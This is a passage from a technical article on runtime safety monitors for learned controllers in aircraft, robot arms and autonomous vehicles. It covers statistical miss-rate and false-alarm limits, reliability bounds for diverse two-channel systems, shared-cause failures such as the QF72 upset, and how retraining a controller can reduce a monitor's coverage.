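| 10% | 2 or lower | 0 |
| 5% | anything at all | – |

If a new failing flight comes from the same source as the nine stored ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. With the threshold at −1, the monitor misses the failure only if the new score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. Nine examples are too few to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent unless the monitor alerts all the time. With 50 examples, the lowest useful limit is about 2 per cent.

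Feldman and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation on a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight counted as unsafe when its sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity. They built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 unsafe flights and the safe flights generated alongside them, and tested it on 500 flights. Their published curves show that the average miss rate stayed below the permitted limit throughout, and that most safe flights triggered no alert over a wide range of limits.

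The monitor performed much better than versions that skipped the forecast, replaced it with a general method of compressing data, or used only the current sideways acceleration. It did not beat a simpler score based on the forecast sideways acceleration. The nearest-neighbour search may therefore be unnecessary when danger depends on one known quantity. Feldman and colleagues expect the search to be more useful for hazards that are hard to calculate in flight, such as structural loads, but have not yet tested it on these.

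The experiment shows that the monitor can predict most failures, but not that a pilot could prevent them. No pilots took part, and a warning of 0.25 seconds gives a person only about enough time to react to a simple signal.

### What the miss-rate limit assumes

The ranking argument requires the new flight to come from the same distribution as the stored ones. This condition fails if the manoeuvre is different, the aircraft's characteristics fall outside the simulated range, or the simulator misrepresents the aircraft.

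Sinha and colleagues calculate how far a change in conditions can push the miss rate above its permitted limit. Apart from a small correction for the number of calibration runs, the excess is at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new conditions at the first fault. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sets of conditions. If the permitted miss rate is 10 per cent and the distance is 0.2, the monitor may miss up to 30 per cent of faults. Engineers rarely know the distance in advance, so the formula is more useful for understanding the risk than for predicting it. In the taxiing study, the experimenters avoided the problem by calibrating with the same controller and the same mixture of weather as in the tests.

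The limit is also an average over many possible calibration sets. Suppose an engineer fixes the scoring rule first, then calibrates it with 50 failures and a 10 per cent limit on missed failures. In 95 per cent of such calibrations, the monitor's true miss rate will fall between about 3 and 19 per cent. An unlucky set of examples can produce a monitor that misses almost twice as many failures as the limit allows, even if conditions never change.

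Finally, the limit says nothing about false alarms. A monitor that alerted on every flight would have a miss rate of zero.

### False-alarm limits per check and per run

A limit on false alarms can apply to each check or to a whole run. The fleet's monitors make 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the operator will receive about 288 false alarms per shift. At 90 seconds each, the operator would need more than seven hours to review them.

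A whole-run limit instead caps the probability of any false alarm during a run, however often the monitor checks. If the limit is 5 per cent per vehicle per shift, the chance of any false alarm across the ten vehicles during a shift is at most 50 per cent.

Two groups published whole-run limits in 2026 for monitors that check *safety certificates*. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and proves the machine safe if the numbers satisfy certain conditions. The control barrier function in the previous section is one example. For machines subject to random disturbances, engineers often use a certificate in which high values mean danger. Its value must never be negative, must be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. Mathematicians call a quantity that does not rise on average a *supermartingale*. If these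 conditions hold and the starting value is 0.05, the machine has at least a 95 per cent chance of never leaving the safe set.

Neural networks can learn certificates from data, but a learned certificate may be wrong in states that the data did not cover. Checking it everywhere takes a lot of computation, since a machine with six variables has a trillion points to check at 100 grid points per variable. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore presents a method that checks only the region the machine could reach in the near future. The method is for machines without random disturbances and needs a reliable bound on where the machine could go. To guarantee a warning in time, each check must finish before the next observation and look ahead by two observation intervals plus the time the fallback needs. For the fleet's vehicle,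 which needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, that means looking 4.5 seconds ahead.

With random disturbances, a single rise in the certificate's value may be chance. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, treat the problem as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, before each observation, stakes part of it on the certificate's value rising by more than the conditions allow:

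> new capital = old capital × (1 + stake × score)

The score is positive if the value rises too much and negative otherwise. While the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the capital on average. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so a monitor that raises its alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent over the whole run.

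Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that climbs a hill in small steps and sometimes slips back. Its certificate allows it to slip at most a quarter of the time. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25. If the monitor always stakes half its capital, a slip multiplies the capital by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. When the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average multiplier is 1. If it slips half the time, the capital typically grows by about 10 per cent per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

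Small violations take much longer to detect. In one set of simulations, a building's heating system lost 8 per cent of its heating. The best of three monitors gave more weight to past observations from similar states. It detected the violation in all 50 runs, but with a median delay of 3,043 observations, or 51 minutes at one observation a second. The other two monitors never detected it. In another system, a 5 per cent loss of control input violated the certificate throughout every run, yet each monitor detected it in fewer than half of the runs.

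The value of a whole-run limit also depends on how long a run lasts. If the fleet's monitors restart for every ten-minute trip, a shift contains 480 runs, and a limit of 5 per cent per run allows an average of 24 false alarms. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, suggest dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among the runs. Dividing 5 per cent among 480 runs would raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 9,600, and the hill robot's monitor would need about 100 steps to raise an alarm instead of 32.

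The limit applies only to alarms raised while the certificate is valid. An operator would also call an alarm false if the certificate had failed but the machine was in no danger. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulations, an added disturbance made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs, but the system never left its safe set. The limit doesn't cover these alarms, although an operator would consider them all false.

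### The robot-arm trial

Cao and colleagues also tested their monitor on a simulated robot arm. A learned controller that works from camera images and written instructions had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or place a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, such as rotating every movement command by 90 or 180 degrees, or pushing the hand with a constant force. They ran each task with each fault from ten starting positions, for a total of 180 faulty runs of up to 15 seconds. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

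With the protective stop, the arm left its safe workspace in 19 of the 180 runs, compared with 83 without it. These figures come from a setting that favours early alarms, in which the monitor's threshold started at 3.7 and rose to 10 by the end of the run. The standard setting kept the threshold at 10 throughout, and a third started it at about 546 and lowered it to 10.

| Setting | Whole-run false-alarm limit | Faulty runs with an alarm | Arm left the workspace despite the stop | Tasks completed with the stop |
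|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early alarms | 27% | 137 | 19 | 10 |
| Standard | 10% | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Late alarms | 10% | 63 | 65 | 12 |

The early setting prevented the most exits, but its false-alarm limit is almost three times as high. In practice, no setting raised an alarm in any of the 30 runs without a fault, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

Most of the remaining exits happened too quickly for the monitor to catch. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 control steps (less than two seconds), before enough evidence had built up. At the early setting, at least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs where the arm would have stayed inside anyway. When the fault was a gentle push of 10 newtons, for example, the arm never left the workspace, but the monitor stopped it in 15 of 30 runs.

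In the trial, the monitor's certificate used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions and joint speeds. A physical robot would have to estimate many of these from its sensors, with some error.

### Assurance for the monitor itself

A monitor that is also a trained model loses much of the advantage of being easy to verify. An autoencoder is as hard to inspect as the network it watches, and may have the same gaps in its training data. Cao and colleagues say that their training method does not necessarily produce a valid certificate. They trained the robot arm's certificate for each task on only 20 fault-free runs and 120 artificial unsafe states.

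Engineers therefore need to test a learned monitor on failures they did not use to build it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5 per cent of dangerous situations, they would need to test it on 59 such situations without a single miss. The fleet encounters five a month, so collecting them would take about a year. Simulation can supply the failures much faster, but the evidence then depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real ones.

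A monitor can also allow for its own uncertainty. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The monitor learns a range for each probability in its model, rather than a single value, and reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. If the data suggest that a vehicle has a 2 to 8 per cent chance of driving onto the runway, the monitor can use 8 per cent.

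Skurka and colleagues call a monitor *cautious* if it never reports a lower risk than the best possible monitor would from the same observations. They prove that theirs is cautious as long as the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. In their experiments, it was also safer and more accurate than monitors trained on the same amount of data without a model. However, engineers have to specify in advance which states exist and which changes between them are possible. If they leave out the possibility that a vehicle turns around on the runway, the monitor will assign that event zero probability, however wide its ranges are.

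## How far the monitor can fail independently of the controller

Experimenters usually test a monitor on faults they introduce themselves, such as reversed steering or sudden rain. In service, the monitor has to detect mistakes the controller makes on its own. If those mistakes happen mostly in situations where the monitor also performs poorly, it may miss many of them despite excellent test results.

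### Hard situations and joint failures

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes each program by the set of situations it handles wrongly. Two programs fail together when a situation belongs to both sets. Keeping the development teams apart doesn't prevent the sets from overlapping, because some situations are difficult for any team.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, turned this idea into a formula for components built by different methods. For a controller and a monitor, it reads:

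> P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor fails) + Cov(*θ*<sub>C</sub>, *θ*<sub>M</sub>)

Each *θ* is a difficulty function, the probability that a component built in a certain way fails in a particular situation. The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for the controller tend to be hard for the monitor too. The model assumes the two failures are independent within any one situation, so any dependence between them comes entirely from differences between situations.

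Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard, and that the controller and the monitor each fail in 10 per cent of the hard ones, independently of each other, and nowhere else. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000. Both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of situations, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million. The difference, 0.000099, is the covariance between their failures.

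The same individual failure rates can produce very different joint rates:

| Where the components fail | Each fails | Both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in every situation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| In 10% of the same hard situations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 |
| In half of a smaller set of the same, harder situations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.000499 |
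| In different hard situations | 1 in 1,000 | Never | −0.000001 |

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the more difficulty varies between situations, the more likely the controller and monitor are to fail together. The last row shows why engineers try to build the monitor by a different method. If the monitor struggles in different situations from the controller, the two can fail together even less often than independent components would.

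In the example with 10 per cent, the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000 overall but one in ten of the controller's failures. If all five of the fleet's dangerous situations each month are controller failures, the monitor misses one every two months on average, compared with one every 200 months, or nearly 17 years, if it failed independently of the controller.

Engineers rarely know the covariance. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Joint failures at those rates would be too rare for experiments to measure how often they occur.

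### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

At higher failure rates, researchers can test independence directly. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to calculate whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

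The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of tests.

If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Programs written by students at different universities also failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed in 323 tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed in all of those and in 936 tests overall. A monitor with the Virginia program's pattern of failures would have missed 35 per cent of the Irvine program's failures, despite failing in only about one in 3,100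 tests. This pair is extreme, and many other pairs never failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

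They warn that the result may not extend to other problems. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their studies. All 27 programs did the same job with the same inputs. A monitor usually does a simpler job than the controller, often with other sensors, so the tenfold excess of joint failures should not be used as an estimate for a monitor and its controller.

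The experiment also did not show that a second version is useless. Airbus flight control systems use diverse software and have flown for many years with apparently no critical failure where that diversity was present. However, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) points out that this record may reflect the quality of each program more than the differences between them. The question is topical again because language models write programs cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many programs written from one specification.

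### A bound without a covariance

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the covariance by changing what engineers need to know about the monitor. They ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could make it miss a failure, instead of how often it does so. Their bound is:

> rate of undetected failures ≤ controller's failure rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect

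If the controller fails once in 1,000 hours and there is one chance in 100 that the monitor is imperfect, undetected failures happen at most once in 100,000 hours on average. The argument has three steps:

1. A failure can go undetected only if the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor would have detected it.
2. If the monitor is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it misses every failure of the controller.
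3. Whether the monitor is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not change from one situation to the next. For a controller with a known failure rate, that fact gives no information about whether the controller will fail in the next hour. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The second step already allows for complete overlap between the two components' failures, so no covariance can break the bound.

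If there is one chance in 100 that the monitor is imperfect, there are 99 chances in 100 that it misses no failures and one chance in 100 that it misses some or all of them. An average can be misleading here because it suggests a monitor that misses one failure in 100. All ten vehicles in the fleet use the same monitor design, so they would share any fault in it.

The idea came from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its main protection software had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was instead required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down, and it was at least conceivable to claim that this second system was perfect. Aircraft guidelines follow similar reasoning. Littlewood and Rushby report that a system can reach level A, the highest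 assurance level, if its monitor meets level A, even when its main component was developed only to level C.

### What "perfect" means

A perfect monitor, in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, never fails critically because of its design, however long it runs. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against written requirements, which may be wrong, so a program can have a valid proof of correctness and still be imperfect.

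Evidence that a monitor is perfect comes from its simplicity, formal proof and thorough analysis. For suitable software, a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is considered credible. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and the developers must then replace the monitor.

The bound covers only detection. Even with a perfect monitor, an operator who has to act on the alarm can respond incorrectly.

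### When the two figures are uncertain

The multiplication in step 3 is valid when the two figures are known. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and the same doubt can affect both estimates.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the developers understood the problem. If they did, the controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, the controller fails once in 100 hours and the monitor has a one in ten chance of being imperfect. Because both figures are bad in the same case, the right calculation is to multiply them within each case and then average the results, which gives one undetected failure in about 10,000 hours. Averaging each figure separately and then multiplying the averages gives one in about 84,000 hours.

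Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to put all such shared doubts into a separate term, *C*, and to assume that both components fail whenever a shared fault is present. For a protection system like Sizewell's, the bound becomes:

> P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *C* + P(main component fails) × P(simple component is imperfect)

If *C* is one in 100,000, the main component fails once in 1,000 demands and the other has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the total is two in 100,000, half of it from *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below one in 100,000 for common causes, so perfecting either component would reduce the total by no more than half.

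Another method gives a confidence level instead of an average. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in one figure and 90 per cent confident in the other has doubts of 5 and 10 per cent, and so can be at least 85 per cent confident in the product of the two figures.

Researchers disagree about how far doubts about the two figures are linked. Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared mechanisms and misunderstood requirements can link them, but that the difficulty of particular situations should not. Zhao and colleagues reply that a failure of the main component may suggest to an assessor that the whole problem is difficult, which is a reason to doubt the simple component too. Zhao and colleagues' position seems safer for a learned controller, since developers often discover which situations are difficult only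 when the controller fails in them.

### False alarms from a monitor that works as designed

Adding a monitor creates the risk of unnecessary interventions. Littlewood and Rushby bound their rate in a similar way:

> rate of needless interventions ≤ rate caused by shared parts + rate if the monitor is imperfect × probability that it is imperfect

An undetected failure can happen only if the controller fails first, but a fault in the monitor alone can cause a needless intervention. If such an intervention is dangerous, the monitor therefore has to meet a much stricter standard. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a one-in-a-million chance that the monitor is imperfect, or one in 1,000 if testing also shows that even an imperfect monitor would seldom intervene needlessly. A modest standard is enough if the intervention is only a warning that the crew can check.

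In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked the data from one of the aircraft's electronic connections and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of a fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a time during the recovery.

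The monitor had worked as designed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate the perfection of the program from the quality of its rule, which may work well in some situations and badly in others. The fleet's braking monitor has the same weakness. Its cautious assumptions cause needless stops, but the formula doesn't count them because the program has no fault.

### Whether a learned monitor can claim perfection

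The flight-test monitor is designed to allow a stated miss rate, such as 10 per cent, so its probability of imperfection is 1. The bound then equals the controller's own failure rate, as it would with no monitor, even though the monitor may detect most failures.

Testing can't establish perfection for other learned monitors either. One would expect a long run without a failure from a perfect program, but also from one that fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues note that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even infinitely many successful tests would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection.

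They therefore propose a weaker standard, *quasi-perfection*. A component is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on a demand is below a small number *ε*, chosen so that it will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system that faces 100 demands in 50 years would need an *ε* of about one in 10,000 for a 99 per cent chance of no failure. If *p* is the probability that the simple component isn't quasi-perfect, the bound is:

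> P(both fail) ≤ *ε* × (1 − *p*) + P(main component fails) × *p*

The first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect component, and the second has the same form as before.

Tests can at least support a claim of quasi-perfection, but an enormous number would be needed. The fleet meets about 600 dangerous situations in ten years. For a 99 per cent chance of missing none of them, its monitor must miss no more than about one in 60,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 180,000 dangerous situations without a miss, which the fleet would take 3,000 years to meet. A simulator could produce that many, but it would have to present each kind of situation in the same proportion as it occurs in operation.

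Engineers could still claim that a learned monitor is perfect if they proved the necessary property after training. They might be able to do this for a learned safety certificate, if software can check its conditions everywhere the machine operates. The claim would then rest on the proof and the model of the machine, not on the training. Engineers could not prove such a property for a detector of unfamiliar images, because nobody has precisely defined which images should trigger it.

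For most learned monitors, engineers have to measure coverage on the failures of the controller the monitor will watch. That measurement can go out of date, because further training changes which failures the controller produces.

### Shared causes of failure

A monitor with no faults of its own can still depend on the same equipment as the controller. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for this:

> rate of undetected failures ≤ rate caused by shared parts + controller's failure rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect

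Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect. Together, these give one undetected failure in a million hours. If both components also use a part that fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, the total rises to 11 in a million hours. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would reduce that total only to 10.1.

**Sensors.** On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Learmonth in Western Australia. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reports that one of the aircraft's three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the data for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, according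 to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

Three air data units did not prevent the 2008 accident on Qantas flight QF72 because the software that processed their readings couldn't handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, according to the passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. Nothing else like it had happened in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and Airbus later redesigned the algorithm. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* records that the unit's manufacturer had not identified this kind of failure in its analysis. Investigators never found out what started the spikes, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*.

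Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. A separate lidar protects the fleet's monitor only if its readings don't pass through software the controller also uses. Similarly, an operator can't independently check an alarm on a display fed by that software.

**Training data.** Whether shared training data does harm depends on the kind of monitor. Sinha and colleagues deliberately trained their detector on the same clear-morning images as the aircraft's position network, because it had to recognise what was unfamiliar to that network. A monitor trained on different images might have treated rain as normal. Shared data is a problem when it is wrong. If the people who labelled the fleet's recordings left out low trailers, the controller may learn to treat a road with a trailer on it as clear, and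 a monitor that learned to find obstacles from the same labels may do so too.

**Specification.** In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers controlled fuel transfer between tanks, and the system put the one it judged healthier in charge. That computer gave correct commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and produced a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both control computers had failed. Both the fuel transfer and the warning failed because the system treated a computer that could not command the pumps as healthy.

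Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers suppressed the separate warning to avoid false alarms. They recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety argument for the whole machine instead of from the requirements for the component it watches. A monitor that checked how fuel was distributed between the tanks would have warned the crew much earlier, and probably with few false alarms.

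Writing two specifications helps only if they differ in substance. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used three specification languages, but one person wrote all three documents. They considered the specifications independent only in syntax.

**Computing hardware.** Littlewood and Rushby leave random hardware failures out of their formulas because engineers understand them better than design faults. Hardware failures matter more in single-chip designs such as Nesti and colleagues' rover. The Airbus A310's system for its slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, instead ran two programs on different microprocessors. It disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. This protects against a fault in one processor, but not against a physical cause that affects both. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because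 one vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Sharing information on purpose

Strict separation can make a monitor needlessly cautious, because the controller often has information that would help it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose letting the monitor use some of this information. Their earlier design, Perception Simplex, finds obstacles with lidar and simple geometry, and stops the car if the learned system has missed one. It has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

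The new design passes the learned system's lane boundaries to the monitor. The monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues restrict which outputs the monitor may use. They allow lane detection because it exchanges no information with the obstacle detector. They exclude steps that prepare images for the obstacle detector, because one fault there could hide an obstacle from both the learned system and the monitor. They also exclude later steps such as route planning, because using them would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

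They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned system overlook a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each combination:

| | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Information can also go from the monitor to the planner. In a separate simulation where the monitor sent the location of the overlooked obstacle, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. If an operator has to restart the car after every stop, sharing information in either direction would save a good deal of work.

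Bansal and colleagues prove that their monitor, which shares information with the controller, still protects the car when obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. When both fail, their formulas give a higher risk for this monitor than for a strictly separate one. Suppose a lane error causes an accident by itself 10 per cent of the time, an overlooked obstacle causes one 50 per cent of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the information-sharing monitor 40 per cent of the time. The risk when both fail is then 55 per cent with no monitor, 28 per cent with the information-sharing monitor and 10 per cent with the separate one.

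The paper describes the extra risk as marginal, but that depends on how often both functions fail together. "Independent" in its proof means only that neither function feeds the other. Their failures may still be correlated, because both use the same camera and lidar. If they also share earlier network layers, a fault in those layers could reach the monitor through the lane boundaries, much like the faults the ban on earlier steps is meant to keep out. Low sun might hide a stationary lorry from the obstacle detector and also shift the lane boundary, so that the monitor places the lorry in the next lane and only releases the throttle.

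The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they assumed working sensors and correct lane detection, and took place in clear daylight. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. That is reasonable for a large or lasting error, which would take the car out of its lane. But a brief error might have no noticeable effect on the steering and still stop the monitor from braking. To estimate the added risk, engineers would need to measure how often lane detection is wrong when the obstacle detector fails. Lane detection could be much more accurate on average than it is in those cases.

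## What retraining the controller does to the monitor

Developers often keep training a learned controller after designing its monitor. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes a promising direction in which a learned component keeps evolving while a safety supervisor watches it and switches to a fail-safe mode when necessary. But the monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous cases it averts, depends on the controller as well as the monitor, so retraining can change it. Terrosi and colleagues therefore call the easy way of assessing an update illusory. That method assumes coverage stays the same and multiplies how often the new controller gets into danger by the share of cases the monitor fails to avert.

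### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Suppose the fleet's monitor can brake, and the ten vehicles get into 60 dangerous situations a year. In 50 of them, a vehicle approaches stopped traffic too fast, and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of the crashes. In the other ten, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the monitor prevents only 30 per cent of the crashes. The table compares two possible updates to the controller, with the monitor unchanged.

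| Controller | Stopped traffic | Pedestrians | Crashes prevented | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 10 | 48 | 80% | 12 |
| Update A | 10 | 10 | 12 | 60% | 8 |
| Update B | 10 | 20 | 15 | 50% | 15 |

Both updates make the controller safer by itself. Update A lowers coverage but also reduces crashes, because it only removes dangerous situations. Update B halves the number of dangerous situations but leads to three more crashes a year, because the controller now makes more of the mistakes that the monitor handles badly. An engineer who assumed that coverage was still 80 per cent would expect six crashes a year after update B instead of 15.

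A safety filter, a monitor that overrides or corrects unsafe commands, does not fully escape this problem even if it has a valid safety proof. The proof holds for any controller, but as *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out, it guarantees nothing outside the conditions the filter was designed for, and the controller affects how often the machine leaves those conditions. For example, a controller that follows other vehicles closely on wet roads will test the monitor's braking model more often than one that keeps its distance.

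A filter can reduce failures with one controller and increase them with another. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compares several filters on two learned controllers. LatentSafe reduced failures from 41 to 30 per cent of runs with a controller trained by trial and error, but failures rose from 44 to 51 per cent with a controller trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. Another filter, UNISafe, reduced failures with both controllers, but it intervened more than a third of the time.

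### The replay experiment

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether further training could make a monitored car less safe. They trained the car's neural network by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The monitor, which has no learned parts, compares two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car is closing on an object ahead, and brakes if the remaining distance is too short.

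The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5. For each of 150 starting points, they chose a route through 15 other locations. They combined every route with four traffic conditions and four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios for each saved controller. The default traffic was 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

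Driving each scenario again with the monitor switched on would not have measured coverage properly. A false alarm early in the trip could slow the car down, so that it never met the hazard it had crashed into the first time. The experimenters therefore replayed recorded runs:

1. The car drives without the monitor until it crashes or reaches its destination, while the simulator records the starting conditions and every command.
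2. The simulator repeats the same commands with the monitor running but unable to brake. Any alert at this stage counts as a false alarm.
3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the monitor becomes able to brake. If the car then avoids the crash, the success counts towards the monitor's coverage.

The experimenters chose two seconds to allow for the car's top speed, the time needed to detect a hazard and the braking distance. An alert three seconds before a crash therefore counts as false, although a human operator might have found it useful.

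### A safer controller in a less safe car

The clearest reversal came with doubled vehicle traffic:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The last row is the first row multiplied by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent:

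> C2: 0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.17
>
> C5: 0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20

By itself, C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2. With the monitor, it crashed 18 per cent more often.

The monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.31 with C5. Training therefore removed 0.21 crashes per kilometre that the monitor could have prevented, and added 0.03 that it could not. This matches the pattern of update B. Terrosi and colleagues don't report what the additional crashes were. They may have happened because a better controller gets further along its route before crashing, and so meets situations that the earlier one never reached.

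With the monitor, C5 also crashed more often than C2 in the other three traffic conditions. Averaged over all four, the rate rose from 0.154 crashes per kilometre for C2 to 0.174 for C5. Combining C5's crash rate without the monitor with the coverage measured for C2 would have given a prediction of 0.107, 39 per cent too low.

Training did make the car safer over the longer run. With the monitor, the average rate was 0.256 for C1 and about a third lower for C5. The monitor also reduced crashes at every stage. But a developer who tested the controllers without the monitor would have chosen C5, even though C2 was safer once the monitor was added.

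The update could also have given an operator more false alarms to check. With doubled vehicle traffic, the monitor raised an alert in 0.4 per cent of safe time steps with C1 and 0.8 per cent with C5. At ten steps a second, that is about 2.4 alerts per minute with C1 and 4.8 with C5, although alerts in successive steps may often have the same cause.

### How far the result extends

These cars were too dangerous for any road. Without the monitor, even C5 in default traffic crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues deliberately used an immature controller because it produced enough crashes to count. They present the result as proof that the effect can happen and don't claim to know how common it is in real vehicles.

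The experiments also covered only one monitor and one training sequence. Each controller had at most 600 crashes in each traffic condition, so the rise from 0.17 to 0.20 could be chance on its own. The increase in all four conditions makes that less likely, and the fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60 is much too large to be chance.

In the replay, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, so the results leave out rear-end collisions after needless braking. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that further training could make these collisions more common if the controller learns bold manoeuvres that make the monitor brake even though the controller would have completed them safely. The experiment also counted a minor bump the same as a serious collision.

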